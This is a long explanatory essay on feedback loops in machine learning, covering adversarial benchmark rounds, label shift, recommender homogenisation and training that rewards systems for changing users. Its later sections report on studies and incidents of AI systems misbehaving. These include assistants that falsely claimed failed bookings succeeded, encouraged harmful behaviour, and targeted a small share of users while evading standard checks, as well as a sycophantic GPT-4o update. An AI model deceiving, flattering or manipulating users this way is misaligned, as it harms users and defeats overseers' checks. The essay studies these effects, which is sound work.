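Three rounds reduce the error from order ε to order ε². If the original data match the population, the first model, A, errs on at most ε of the population. A's errors make up half the data for the second model, B. B errs on at most ε of that data, so it repeats at most a fraction 2ε of A's errors, and both models are wrong on at most 2ε² of the population. A's errors and B's errors each make up a third of the data for the third model, C. C also errs on at most ε of its data, so it repeats at most a fraction 3ε of either model's errors. Since B may err on up to 2ε of the population, C's errors overlap with A's on at most 3ε² of the population and with B's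 on at most 6ε². A majority vote fails only where at least two models are wrong, so its error is at most the sum of the three overlaps, 11ε². If ε is 1%, the final error is at most 0.11%.

After that, progress can stall. Shirali and colleagues prove that for sufficiently flexible classes of models, there are cases where the error never falls below ε²/8, no matter how many rounds follow or how the benchmark weights the data and votes. The cause is forgetting, which can happen because each earlier model's errors become a smaller share of the data as rounds accumulate. After 100 rounds, each share is only about 1%, so if ε is 1%, a new model could get all of one earlier model's errors wrong and still meet its target.

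A fourth round can still help. With ε at 1%, the two bounds are 0.11% and about 0.001%, which leaves plenty of room for improvement, and the lower one describes a worst case, so the 20-round experiment is compatible with the theorem. To see whether stalling happens outside the worst case, the researchers simulated the process on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and SNLI, a language-inference dataset. The error levelled off above zero on both, even though they had removed every example that a base model couldn't classify.

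Label noise makes the problem worse. Suppose the labels of 2% of cases are coin flips and a model is right about everything else. Its predictions differ from the recorded labels on 1% of cases, all of them randomly labelled. After three rounds of collecting such errors, they make up three quarters of the dataset, and randomly labelled cases make up 75.5% in total. The theorem also covers imperfect models, provided the randomly labelled share exceeds ε and the number of rounds isn't too large. Having other people check each label, as in the language-inference studies, can remove some of this noise.

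Shirali and colleagues also analyse a design that runs three of these three-round processes in sequence. Each process produces a combined model by voting, and that model's errors are added to the starting data for the next process. The three combined models vote at the end. This reduces the error to order ε³. It does not reach ε⁴, the square of ε², because the later processes start from data that no longer resemble the population, which weakens their guarantee. The design takes nine rounds of annotation, and a deeper version would take 27, more than any study they knew of had attempted.

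### Predicting the next mix of classes

Demirel and colleagues use dynamic benchmarking as their main example and try to adjust a model before the next round's data arrive. They keep a pretrained classifier fixed and add a small neural network that predicts the next round's class shares from the classifier's accuracy on each class. This network's training examples each pair one completed round's class accuracies with the shares that followed.

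The method then gives each class a score and picks the highest:

score of class i = (predicted share of i / share of i in the original training data) × classifier's probability for i.

In the plant app from the softmax example, flowers and ferns were equally common at first, and the next round had 27% flowers and 73% ferns. If the classifier gives a photograph a 60% chance of showing a flower, the adjusted scores are 0.54 × 0.6 = 0.32 for flower and 1.46 × 0.4 = 0.58 for fern, so the answer becomes fern.

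This is the best possible correction under label shift if the classifier's probabilities and the predicted shares are accurate. The paper defines label shift as keeping P(X|Y) fixed, but its proposition about the correction assumes that P(Y|X) is fixed. This looks like a slip, because the classifier's original probabilities would then still be right and need no correction.

The correction also changes the accuracy on each class, and therefore the class shares in the next round of data. To account for this, the training procedure gives the network the previous adjusted model's accuracy on each class.

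Demirel and colleagues simulated 200 rounds on image and text datasets, setting the class shares with the softmax rule without giving the network the rule. The network typically adapted within ten updates. Under the strongest shift, it raised average accuracy over an unadjusted classifier by 3.31 percentage points on CIFAR100 and 4.25 on ImageNet100, two image datasets with 100 classes each. Using the true shares would have raised it by 9.4 and 6.88 points. On two text datasets, the network raised accuracy by 2.83 and 1.3 points. Retraining the classifier on each round's labelled data did worse than leaving it unchanged, because the retrained classifier fitted a mix of classes that was about to change.

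The network can also help choose between models before deployment. The table shows the accuracy of three CIFAR100 models on balanced data and on the data that followed deployment, along with the network's forecast of their accuracy after deployment.

| Model | Before deployment | After deployment | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.60% | 72.50% | 76.42% |
| 2 | 82.12% | 78.72% | 77.66% |
| 3 | 81.80% | 75.90% | 77.53% |

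Model 1 starts in first place and ends in last. The network forecasts the final order correctly, but it predicts a gap of only 1.2 points between the best and worst models, when the real gap is 6.2. Three models on one dataset are also too few to show how often it would pick the right model.

As with the plant app, model 2's higher score after deployment doesn't by itself make it the better choice. If the mix changed only because developers sought out difficult classes, model 1 may still work slightly better for users.

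All these experiments simulated the shift. The network had to learn a fixed formula that depended only on the accuracies it was given, whereas real annotators have their own habits and may change them. The network's success shows that such a formula can be learned from a few rounds of data, but not that real data collection follows one.

### Tests that models helped to select

A language model's score can change with the mix of test questions, even if the model stays the same. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) compared different ways of sampling a test and found that a model's accuracy varied by an average of 3.39 points in English and 4.95 in Korean. Using models to help choose the questions can also favour some models over others.

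*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) used each of 18 models to filter four language datasets, removing the examples that were easy for that model. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on one of the full datasets, but none exceeded 45% after the strongest model had filtered it. The ranking changed with the choice of filter, and models built on the same pretrained model as the filter did especially badly. Some of the changes in ranking may be noise, since chance was about 33% and small differences can reorder models that all score close to chance.

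Newer benchmarks often use a panel of models and drop questions that too many of them answer correctly. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, proves that a panel member can't gain from its own vote when the same answers are used to filter the questions and to score the models. Suppose a question is kept if fewer than two of four models get it right, and consider 100 questions that exactly one of the other three answers correctly. If the fourth model gets 60 of them right, those 60 are dropped and the 40 it got wrong remain. On BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, this penalty carried over to the model's answers in a different prompt format. Filling half the panel with models from one line also put other models from that line at a modest disadvantage.

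The effect on published rankings seems limited so far. Li examined questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, that were kept in its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The order of models changed more on these questions than on comparable sets, but mainly among models scoring near chance and descendants of Llama 2, whose family had held half the votes on which questions to keep. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) varied how strongly a question had to provoke bias to be included in its test, and the rankings stayed almost the same.

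Using models' responses to filter questions can also favour the models used. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, keeps harmful questions that at least two of five model families refused to answer. Models from those families scored higher on average, which the paper attributes to the strong safety training of the Claude and GPT models among them. The comparison group contained only three models, so this is hard to confirm. *ArenaBencher* (2025) uses feedback from a varied pool of models to avoid tailoring new questions to one model's weaknesses.

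Selecting questions that models fail can also collect flawed questions, much as the theorem on label noise would suggest. Phang and colleagues found that their filters favoured examples on which human annotators disagreed. *RTL-BenchMT* (2026) reports a similar problem in tests of code for designing computer chips. Roughly 5–10% of the tasks were ambiguous, and a large fraction of the tasks that models consistently failed were flawed.

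### Training language models on their failures

Developers now have language models write new training examples based on an earlier model's mistakes. Several systems try to keep the new model from learning too much from those mistakes. Forge, the system in *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026), writes examples where a correction should apply, where it shouldn't, and on the boundary between the two. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to infer which skills the model lacks, then generates new exercises for those skills instead of training directly on the failed examples. The *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes training a document-reading model on failure-based examples mixed with ordinary data in a set proportion. The developers also keep the sources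 of validation examples out of the whole process, so that they don't test the model on variants of its training examples.

Atreja, White and colleagues (2026), in *Pioneer Agent*, automate the cycle for small language models in commercial use. When their system improves a model that is already fine-tuned, 40–60% of the new training data are correct examples, including corrected failures. Another 25–35% are similar-looking inputs with a different right answer, and 10–20% come from the model's earlier training data. The system accepts the new model only if, on a separate set of cases, it gets at most two wrong that the old model got right. In seven tests with increasingly noisy records, the system improved or maintained performance every time, while simple retraining lowered it by up to 43 points. The records were synthetic, so the tests don't show how often such losses occur in real services.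 The limit is also stricter when the developer checks more cases, since two new errors are 4% of a set of 50 but 0.2% of a set of 1,000.

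## Do recommendation systems make people's choices more alike?

A recommendation system usually collects most of its data on items it already rates highly, whereas developers who train on failures look for cases where a model does badly. A music app, for example, chooses which songs to show, people click only on songs they see, and the next model learns from those clicks. The resulting distortion is called exposure bias. A missing click may mean that someone disliked a song or never saw it.

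Suppose two songs are equally good, and each gets a click from 20% of the people who notice it. A music app shows both to 1,000 people, with song A at the top, where everyone notices it, and song B below, where only half do. A gets 200 clicks and B gets 100. A model that ranks songs by clicks keeps A on top, and after ten rounds A leads by 2,000 clicks to 1,000. Even if 30% of the people who noticed B clicked on it, B would get only 150 clicks a round and stay second. It would have to be more than twice as appealing as A to overtake it.

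Hardt's result that retraining recovers the right ranking doesn't apply here, because it assumes that an item's boost is proportional to its predicted score. The top song gets the same large boost however small its lead.

### Exposure, choices and preferences

The app may show people fewer kinds of song, and their choices may change as a result, even if they would still enjoy the songs they no longer see. Hearing one style over and over may also change their preferences. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) calls narrower exposure a filter bubble and the reinforcement of interests an echo chamber.

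Changed choices need not be more alike. Researchers use three measures to find out:

- **Individual diversity** is how widely one person's choices are spread over different items.
- **Collective diversity** is how evenly everyone's choices, taken together, are spread over the items.
- **User similarity** is how much two people's choices overlap. The usual measure is the Jaccard index, the number of items both people chose divided by the number that at least one of them chose.

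In a hypothetical example, four listeners each play only their own favourite out of four songs. A recommender then leads each of them to give half their plays to a second song. The listener whose favourite is A adds B, and the other three add A.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Songs each person plays | 1 | 2 |
| Shares of all plays (A, B, C, D) | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 50%, 25%, 12.5%, 12.5% |
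| Average overlap between two listeners | 0 | 0.44 |

Everyone now hears more variety, but the group's plays are concentrated on A and the listeners have more in common. Two common measures of concentration rise. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all items are equally popular and close to 1 when a few get nearly all the plays, goes from 0 to 0.31. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the items' squared shares of plays, goes from 0.25 to 0.34.

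### Two early simulations

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated 100 users with fixed preferences who each chose one item per round. It compared four common kinds of recommender with an ideal one that had exact data on how much each user would enjoy each item. This benchmark is sensible because people with similar tastes ought to make some of the same choices.

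When the system was trained only once, similar users became slightly more alike than they would have under ideal recommendations, but the difference later faded. With retraining every round, the difference kept growing, without any matching gain in enjoyment. Users who got less enjoyment generally had more in common with their nearest neighbour.

The simulation gave recommenders little chance to be useful, though. On average, users knew 98% of an item's value to them before choosing, so they could learn very little from a ranking. Yet the ranking strongly influenced their choices. To be chosen, an item ranked tenth had to look more than six times as attractive as the item ranked first.

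Jiang and colleagues model preferences that change. In the basic case, a click raises a user's interest in an item, and ignoring the item lowers it. A user with neutral interest clicks half the time, so their interest is as likely to rise as to fall. Once it reaches 1 on the model's scale, the user clicks 73% of the time, and each click raises it further. Interests eventually become extreme even if the system recommends items at random, and they do so faster if it picks the user's favourites. This result follows almost directly from the assumption that clicking increases interest, which wouldn't hold for people who get tired of a song after fifty plays.

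### Simulated shoppers and listeners

*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) started from real purchases by 2,191 American Amazon customers in 1,561 product categories, such as vitamins. After six months of real data, it simulated 24 months of shopping. For each simulated purchase, the customer chose from the recommender's list of 20 categories with a probability called the adoption rate, and otherwise chose independently. The recommender was retrained every month on the latest four months of data. The study tested seven recommenders at six adoption rates, from 0 to 1.

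As adoption rose from 0 to 1, individual customers' purchases became more evenly spread, and their average Gini coefficient fell by between 11% and 35%. The effect on customers as a group depended on the algorithm. LightGCN, which learns from the network of links between customers and their purchases, ended up recommending only the 20 most popular categories. Under it, collective diversity fell by 28%, and the average overlap between customers rose by 110%. With NeuMF, a neural network, collective diversity was about the same at full adoption as at none, and overlap fell by 33%. NeuMF was also the most accurate of the seven algorithms, so higher accuracy didn't require less variety here.

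Largely the same team then compared Amazon with the music service Last.fm in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026). They ran eight recommenders at five adoption rates, again retraining them monthly for 24 months. During the first year, each model learned from all the data so far. After that, it learned from the latest twelve months plus the original real data.

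| As adoption rises from 0 to 1 | Amazon | Last.fm |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's choices | Slightly more even with most recommenders | Much more even |
| Collective Gini coefficient | Generally rises, from 0.71 to 0.95 with SpectralCF | Changes little |
| Overlap between users | More than doubles with three recommenders | Rises by 15% at most |

The researchers suggest that users stayed more distinct on Last.fm because its data were sparser. The Last.fm data had 366 listeners and 9,254 artists, while the Amazon data had 1,021 customers and 1,448 items.

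In a test before the simulation began, the three recommenders that later concentrated purchases most sharply on Amazon (SpectralCF, DCN-V2 and BPR) recommended only 2%, 4% and 7% of the items. The other five recommended between 39% and 71%. Much of the concentration may therefore come from the narrow range of items recommended from the start, not from retraining. Neither study reports results without retraining, which would help separate the two causes.

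The 2026 study also tracked individuals' choices over time and found that they became steadily less even at every adoption rate. The researchers conclude that the apparent gain in individual diversity is illusory because the loop gradually narrows what people consume. I find this unconvincing because the decline also occurred at an adoption rate of zero, when nobody was following the recommendations, and because the measure of unevenness, the Gini coefficient, tends to rise as a person's history gets longer. For example, someone who buys coffee half the time and something new the other half has a Gini coefficient of 0 after two purchases but 0.33 after ten, although their habits haven't changed.

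The gains from higher adoption are also hard to interpret, because the same measure covers only the items a person has already chosen. A customer who buys only coffee scores 0, the most even score possible, while one who buys nine coffees and one tea scores 0.4. The researchers note that SpectralCF's apparent gain on Last.fm came from people dividing their listening differently among familiar artists, not from exploring new ones.

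### Evidence from Netflix

The largest recent field experiment found that better recommendations made viewing less concentrated. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) studied 8.56 million Netflix subscribers for 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, and the other received every improvement that engineers released. The improvements lowered the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of concentration, by 5.7% for recommendations and 1.2% for plays.

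Viewing moved from the top 5% of titles to moderately popular ones, while the least popular half hardly gained. Subscribers also watched 0.37% more hours, so the new mix doesn't seem to have put them off. The researchers, who all worked for Netflix, explain that a recommender suggests hits when it can't predict what else a person would like. A better one needs less data to find good matches, but the least popular titles still have too little.

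This may explain part of the conflict with the simulations, which include older methods. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) used a statistical model of viewers' choices to estimate the effect of replacing Netflix's current recommender.

| Replacement | Engagement | HHI | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation, a standard older method | −4% | +37.5% | +1.1% |
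| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% | −0.1% |
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% | −0.7% |

By these estimates, viewing under Netflix's current system is nearly as varied as it would be with random recommendations. The two measures of concentration give different estimates of how much the older methods would matter, because the HHI depends mostly on the biggest hits and the Gini coefficient on the whole catalogue. The model's predictions of how viewers would switch between titles had a correlation of 0.86 with the results of a five-week experiment that changed which kinds of title people saw. But the estimates cover only a change of recommender and leave out the effect of retraining on the new data for several years.

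### A campaign that changed the feed

Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, come closer to observing the loop. For a week in 2022, a large Chinese short-video platform boosted clips in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. It showed randomly chosen users at most one boosted clip each, between 1 and 5 a.m. Their late-night use rose by 14.75% compared with the control group, and overall use of the app stayed higher for weeks after the boost ended.

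Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had been showing some users too few celebrity videos to detect their interest in them. The campaign supplied the missing data, and the system went on recommending related videos. If they are right, a brief change in exposure altered later recommendations on a real platform, though here the feedback loop filled a gap in the system's data instead of narrowing the feed. The effect is surprisingly large for one boosted clip in a feed of about 400 videos a day. The campaign may also have changed some users' habits directly, which would be hard to distinguish from a change in the recommender.

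### Do slanted recommendations change minds?

Audits of YouTube have produced conflicting results on whether it creates filter bubbles. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes one audit that found a bubble, especially strong for right-leaning users, and another, covering 800 political channels, that found the algorithm favoured mainstream and politically neutral content. Such audits measure what the system recommends but not how it affects viewers.

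In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how such systems affect viewers in four experiments with 8,883 people. In three of the experiments, participants used a site that looked like YouTube. They watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then repeatedly chose the next one from four recommendations. Either two or three of the four took the same side as the video they had just watched.

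The more slanted mix led liberals to pick liberal videos 6 percentage points more often and conservatives to pick them 12 points less often. Choosing at random would have produced a shift of about 12 points, so most of the change probably reflects the videos offered. Policy attitudes barely changed. Nearly all the differences were indistinguishable from zero, and the clear exceptions were 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the fourth experiment, participants watched preset sequences of videos, and sequences that became more extreme had no more effect than those that didn't.

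The sessions lasted 23 minutes on average, and the researchers say they can't rule out effects from months of viewing or effects on a small, susceptible group. The site used recommendations collected in advance, which didn't adapt to participants' clicks. The experiments therefore tested whether slanted exposure changes choices and attitudes, but not the feedback loop in which the system is retrained on those choices.

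### Short trials and long simulations

Many trials are too short to detect gradual change. *WatchLens* (2026) describes one that switched people between similar and varied video recommendations after two days. People returned to the home feed more often when the recommendations were varied, but two days is too short to tell whether their tastes would drift. If a feedback loop narrowed people's choices by 0.5% a month, a 60-day trial would have to detect a change of only 1%, even though the narrowing would reach about 17% after three years.

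A trial can also fail to reveal the feedback loop if both groups add data to the same record, as in the Los Angeles police trial. If 1% of users get a new recommender that learns from everyone's clicks, 99% of its data still come from users of the old one.

Simulations avoid both problems, but researchers have to decide how the simulated people behave. In the Amazon simulations, 80% of the options for an independent purchase were either popular items or things the customer had bought before, so some concentration was likely even without a recommender. Adding boredom, price or a friend's advice could change the results. Barlacchi and colleagues note that their model omits price sensitivity and novelty-seeking, among other things.

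### Recording what people saw

To correct for exposure, a platform needs a record of it. Chaney and colleagues recommend logging what the recommender did alongside what users did. The music app would record which songs each person saw, in what positions and under which version of the model.

The app could then divide each song's clicks by the number of people who probably noticed it. In the first example, that gives 200/1,000 for A and 100/500 for B, or 20% for both. If B were the better song, its 150 clicks would give 150/500, or 30%, and it would move to the top. This is the same inverse-probability weighting that corrects patrol data.

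The app can swap the two songs for a random group of users to learn that only half the audience notices the second position. If A gets half as many clicks per person in second place as in first, the position must be the cause, since the song is the same. Zielnicki and colleagues make a similar distinction in their model by estimating a separate effect for each of four areas of Netflix's homepage. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues found that weighting could raise users' enjoyment and make their choices less alike under repeated retraining.

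Weighting can't help with unseen songs, just as it can't with unpatrolled areas, so the app also has to play unfamiliar songs to some listeners. This is riskier if exposure changes preferences. Jiang and colleagues found that random exploration can speed up the drift to extreme interests, because it helps the system find the items that reinforce themselves fastest. They suggest limiting how often a user sees any one item, which requires a steady supply of new ones. *Evolution of Filter Bubbles and Polarization in News Recommendation* (2023) reports that recalibrating recommendations in a simulation of political news slowed polarisation but didn't eliminate it.

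Exposure logs also matter when developers compare recommenders on old clicks. A new system that favours B will score badly on data from an app that always put A first, even if listeners would prefer B. Chaney and colleagues warn that such tests favour systems similar to the one that produced the data. They add that this may affect research on popular public datasets such as MovieLens, which comes from a website with its own film recommender.

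## Can a system be rewarded for changing its users?

A recommender that predicts clicks can become more accurate either by learning more about its users or because they become easier to predict, when their tastes narrow or the unpredictable ones leave. In most of the cases so far, changes in the users were a side effect. A voice assistant's average accuracy rises when speakers with an unfamiliar accent leave, but its training only fitted the data it had, and would have done the same if their departure had lowered the average. This differs from training that favours a model because of how it changes people.

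In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike study whether a system can be rewarded for changing its users. They are concerned that a score specifies what a system should achieve but not how. They don't consider every self-caused shift harmful, since a collision alarm that makes drivers brake also changes its own data.

Suppose half of a news site's readers are partisans, whose clicks it predicts with 90% accuracy, and half are moderates, whose clicks it predicts with 70% accuracy, so its overall accuracy is 80%. A second version leads with inflammatory stories and is two percentage points less accurate for each group, so it starts at 78%. Within a month, it has driven away so many moderates that they make up only 10% of its readers, and its accuracy is 0.9 × 88% + 0.1 × 68% = 86%. Training that scores each prediction separately favors the first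 version. A manager who gives each version its own audience for a month and keeps the more accurate one will choose the second, without intending to drive moderates away.

### Hidden and revealed incentives

Krueger and colleagues say an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would raise the score. The incentive is revealed if a learner with enough capacity and training would learn to show the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden if it would not. On the news site, the incentive to drive moderates away is always present, but it is hidden when predictions are scored one at a time and revealed by the monthly comparison. A learner may still fail to act on a revealed incentive, for instance because it can't learn which stories drive people away.

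Hiding a recommender's incentive to change people's tastes does not forbid it from changing them, and it may still do so by accident. Krueger and colleagues often prefer hiding the incentive to rewarding a system for keeping tastes fixed, because people also change their minds for good reasons, such as a convincing argument.

The monthly comparison is an outer loop, a procedure that selects or adjusts learners according to their results while ordinary training runs inside it. Krueger and colleagues mostly used population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. At fixed intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate.

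### Two small tests

In one simple test, a learner predicts two random numbers each round, both zero on average, and its loss is the squared error. The intended answer is zero for both. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other will be exactly zero in the next round. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, the intended answer gives an average loss of 2 per round. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current loss and lowers the next round's by 1, so a learner that kept doing it would average about 1.25.

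Ordinary gradient descent passed this test because it treats the current round as fixed and moves both predictions towards zero. When the researchers added population-based training with many learners, the predictions often rose above 0.5.

The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
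| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | +0.5 | 0 |

Whatever the learner did before, defecting gains half a point now and loses a full point in the next round. A learner that values only the current reward should therefore always defect, although it would earn more by always cooperating. Cooperation counts as failure because it means training has favoured an action for its later effects. Learners without an outer loop almost never failed. When population-based training was the outer loop, larger populations and shorter intervals led to more failures.

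Some populations failed even when selection took place after every round, so that the outer loop's time horizon was no longer than the learners'. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection was then acting on a correlation: a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, and is now receiving the benefit.

Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the reward of each action from experience, can make this mistake without any outer loop. If it usually repeats its last move, it mostly compares cooperating after cooperation, which has a reward of 0, with defecting after defection, which has a reward of −0.5. In 10 of 30 runs it kept cooperating most of the time. To get this result, the researchers had to start it after a cooperative round and give it one bad memory of defecting. Without that start it always learned to defect. The result shows that a short-sighted learner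 can fail the test, but is weak evidence of how often one would.

### Swapping the audiences

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which rotates learners through separate copies of the environment so that the benefits of each learner's actions go to the next learner. If the news site swapped the two versions' audiences every day, the inflammatory version would no longer be the only one to benefit when moderates leave.

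Swapping reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, and Q-learning passed every time with swapping. The main exception was a population of ten learners with selection after every round, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

It didn't work in a larger simulation of news recommendation, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Seeing an article made a user type more interested in similar articles, and types that liked what they saw used the service more. The researchers trained 20 small neural networks to predict clicks, with and without selecting the most accurate ones every ten steps, and repeated the comparison 20 times.

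Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests change faster and further, and sped up changes in the mix of users. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically dominated. At equal accuracy, selection was associated with more change in users above 60% accuracy and less change below it. This suggests that a recommender has to be fairly good before it can benefit from the incentive to change users.

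Context swapping had little effect on these changes. Krueger and colleagues explain that the audiences become less alike, so a recommender that suits one may not suit the next. A real service would probably have the same problem.

Both the models and the population changed in this simulation, but the population was bound to change because the researchers assumed that exposure alters interests and loyalty. The informative result is that selection increased the change, but only when the user types started out about equally common and the mix of users could change faster than their interests.

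### What would have to be true of a real service

A real system can learn to change its users only if it can affect them, the effect raises its score, and training credits it for the effect.

There is good evidence that chatbots can affect people. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of a chatbot that sought a relationship with them to different degrees. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Those given relationship-seeking versions were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended than those given relationship-avoiding versions, and the gap widened over the month. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), which included a trial with three weeks of conversations,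 reports that flattering chatbots can also affect how people feel about each other. Both studies found changes in users, but nobody retrained the models on people's reactions, so neither study tested a feedback loop.

Whether such changes raise a system's score depends on what the operator measures. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the others in the first session, but 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. A system judged on ratings after each conversation would therefore have gained less as its users changed. But these versions increased participants' intention to seek AI companionship in future, so a system judged on return visits might have gained from the same month of use.

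Some harmful changes to users go with high ratings. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. The most common severe risk, to beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 of 1.5 million conversations. In a separate sample of rated conversations, those with moderate or severe risks got a larger share of thumbs-up than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief with the assistant's help. Conversations in which users had acted on its advice and regretted it got a smaller share. Users may therefore penalise harms they notice and reward harms they don't, although nobody knows how the same people would have rated a better answer.

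Credit is the hardest condition to establish. Training on ratings usually credits a reply with the rating it received, but not with what the same person does next month. Ordinary retraining similarly fits a model to data produced under the last model, without accounting for the data the new one will produce. A/B testing, in which a company gives different versions to different users and compares the results, is closer to the outer loop. If the company keeps the version whose users return most often, it credits that version with any change in its users that makes them return.

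Such tests are a weak form of selection. Choosing one of eight candidates five times a year supplies at most 15 bits of information, which is far too little to build up an elaborate strategy but enough to pick a flattering model over a more candid one if both are already among the candidates.

### Training on thumbs-up

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small language models on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a trip but the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and disliked hearing about it, so the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, some users wanted encouragement for harmful behaviour such as drug use, and the assistant learned to give it.

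The assistant could also learn to treat users differently. When only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, it learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and behaved properly with everyone else. A random check of 50 conversations would have a 36% chance of including none of these users. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between the assistant and the original model.

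The remedies were unreliable. Adding safety examples, even until they made up as much as 75% of the training data, had little effect in the therapy setting. Filtering out harmful conversations with another language model stopped the false booking confirmations, but the assistant then learned to talk users out of booking.

These experiments show changes in the model rather than in its users. The closest they came to changing a user was a setting in which the assistant could encourage someone to try something harmful, and the person's later ratings in the same conversation depended on what they did. The assistant learned to influence people for this later reward. But Williams and colleagues had built the reward into the simulation by making the harmful choice turn out pleasantly, and they call this set-up unrealistic. No user carried a change over into the next round of training.

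In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which replies would get a heart reaction, then trained versions of Meta's assistant partly on its predictions. Users normally gave a heart to about one message in 1,000. In a live test, the version with the strongest such training got 28% more hearts, while its helpfulness score fell by 16%.

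That version also said "bye" in 2.8% of its replies, up from 0.72%, and sometimes ended conversations for no reason. People often give a heart when they are about to leave, so the assistant had learned to imitate the end of a conversation. This is again a change in the model, and Han and colleagues didn't measure any change in users. One would expect a system that had learned to keep people talking to do the opposite, so the result fits the idea that training credited each reply only with the user's reaction to that reply.

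### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to reverse it. The update made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

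OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and so did a small A/B test. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the model because users seemed to like it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that, according to four employees, users in the A/B test were also more likely to come back daily to the version that OpenAI chose.

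The model had clearly changed, and ratings probably contributed. Return visits may have helped it pass the final selection, much as an outer loop would. No published measurement shows that the update changed its users, or that such a change is why they came back. They may have come back because they had enjoyed the flattery from the first day.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. These cases suggest that the assistant can seriously affect some individuals. But the crises weren't confined to the few days of the withdrawn update, and the version that OpenAI restored was also rather flattering. When the company later prepared to retire GPT-4o, Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, perhaps 100,000 people, still used it every day and that some were protesting.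 Using the model may have made these people attached to it, or they may have liked its style to begin with.

OpenAI has since added tests for flattery and said it will block a launch over such problems even when A/B tests look good. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company says it doesn't aim to hold people's attention, but it still tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly as a sign of usefulness. This measure is reasonable because people return to useful tools, but it can't distinguish usefulness from attachment.

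### The case for worrying about severe risks

Writers on severe AI risk care about this incentive because it can arise without anyone intending it. They have long worried that an advanced system might gain influence over the world simply because influence helps it score well. The two small tests show how a routine change to training can bring out such behaviour while the score itself stays the same. Human judgment is also one of the main ways to correct an AI system. A system that gains by changing its judges could get better ratings as its behaviour got worse, and it would have changed the people best placed to object.

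Sharma and colleagues connect their findings to two scenarios. In Paul Christiano's "you get what you measure", people gradually lose the ability to see what is happening and judge it by their own values. In Kulveit and colleagues' "gradual disempowerment" (2025), AI displaces people from the economy and culture until they can no longer steer either. A rate of one in 1,000 conversations is far from either outcome. The worry is what happens when training methods get better at optimizing for distant rewards and many more people rely on the systems.

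### The sceptical reply

One objection is that no real case has yet shown every link of the argument together. Learning to pursue distant rewards is also hard. When Williams and colleagues extended their training to as many as ten steps, it became unstable and produced no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to the training method, so the difficulty may be temporary.

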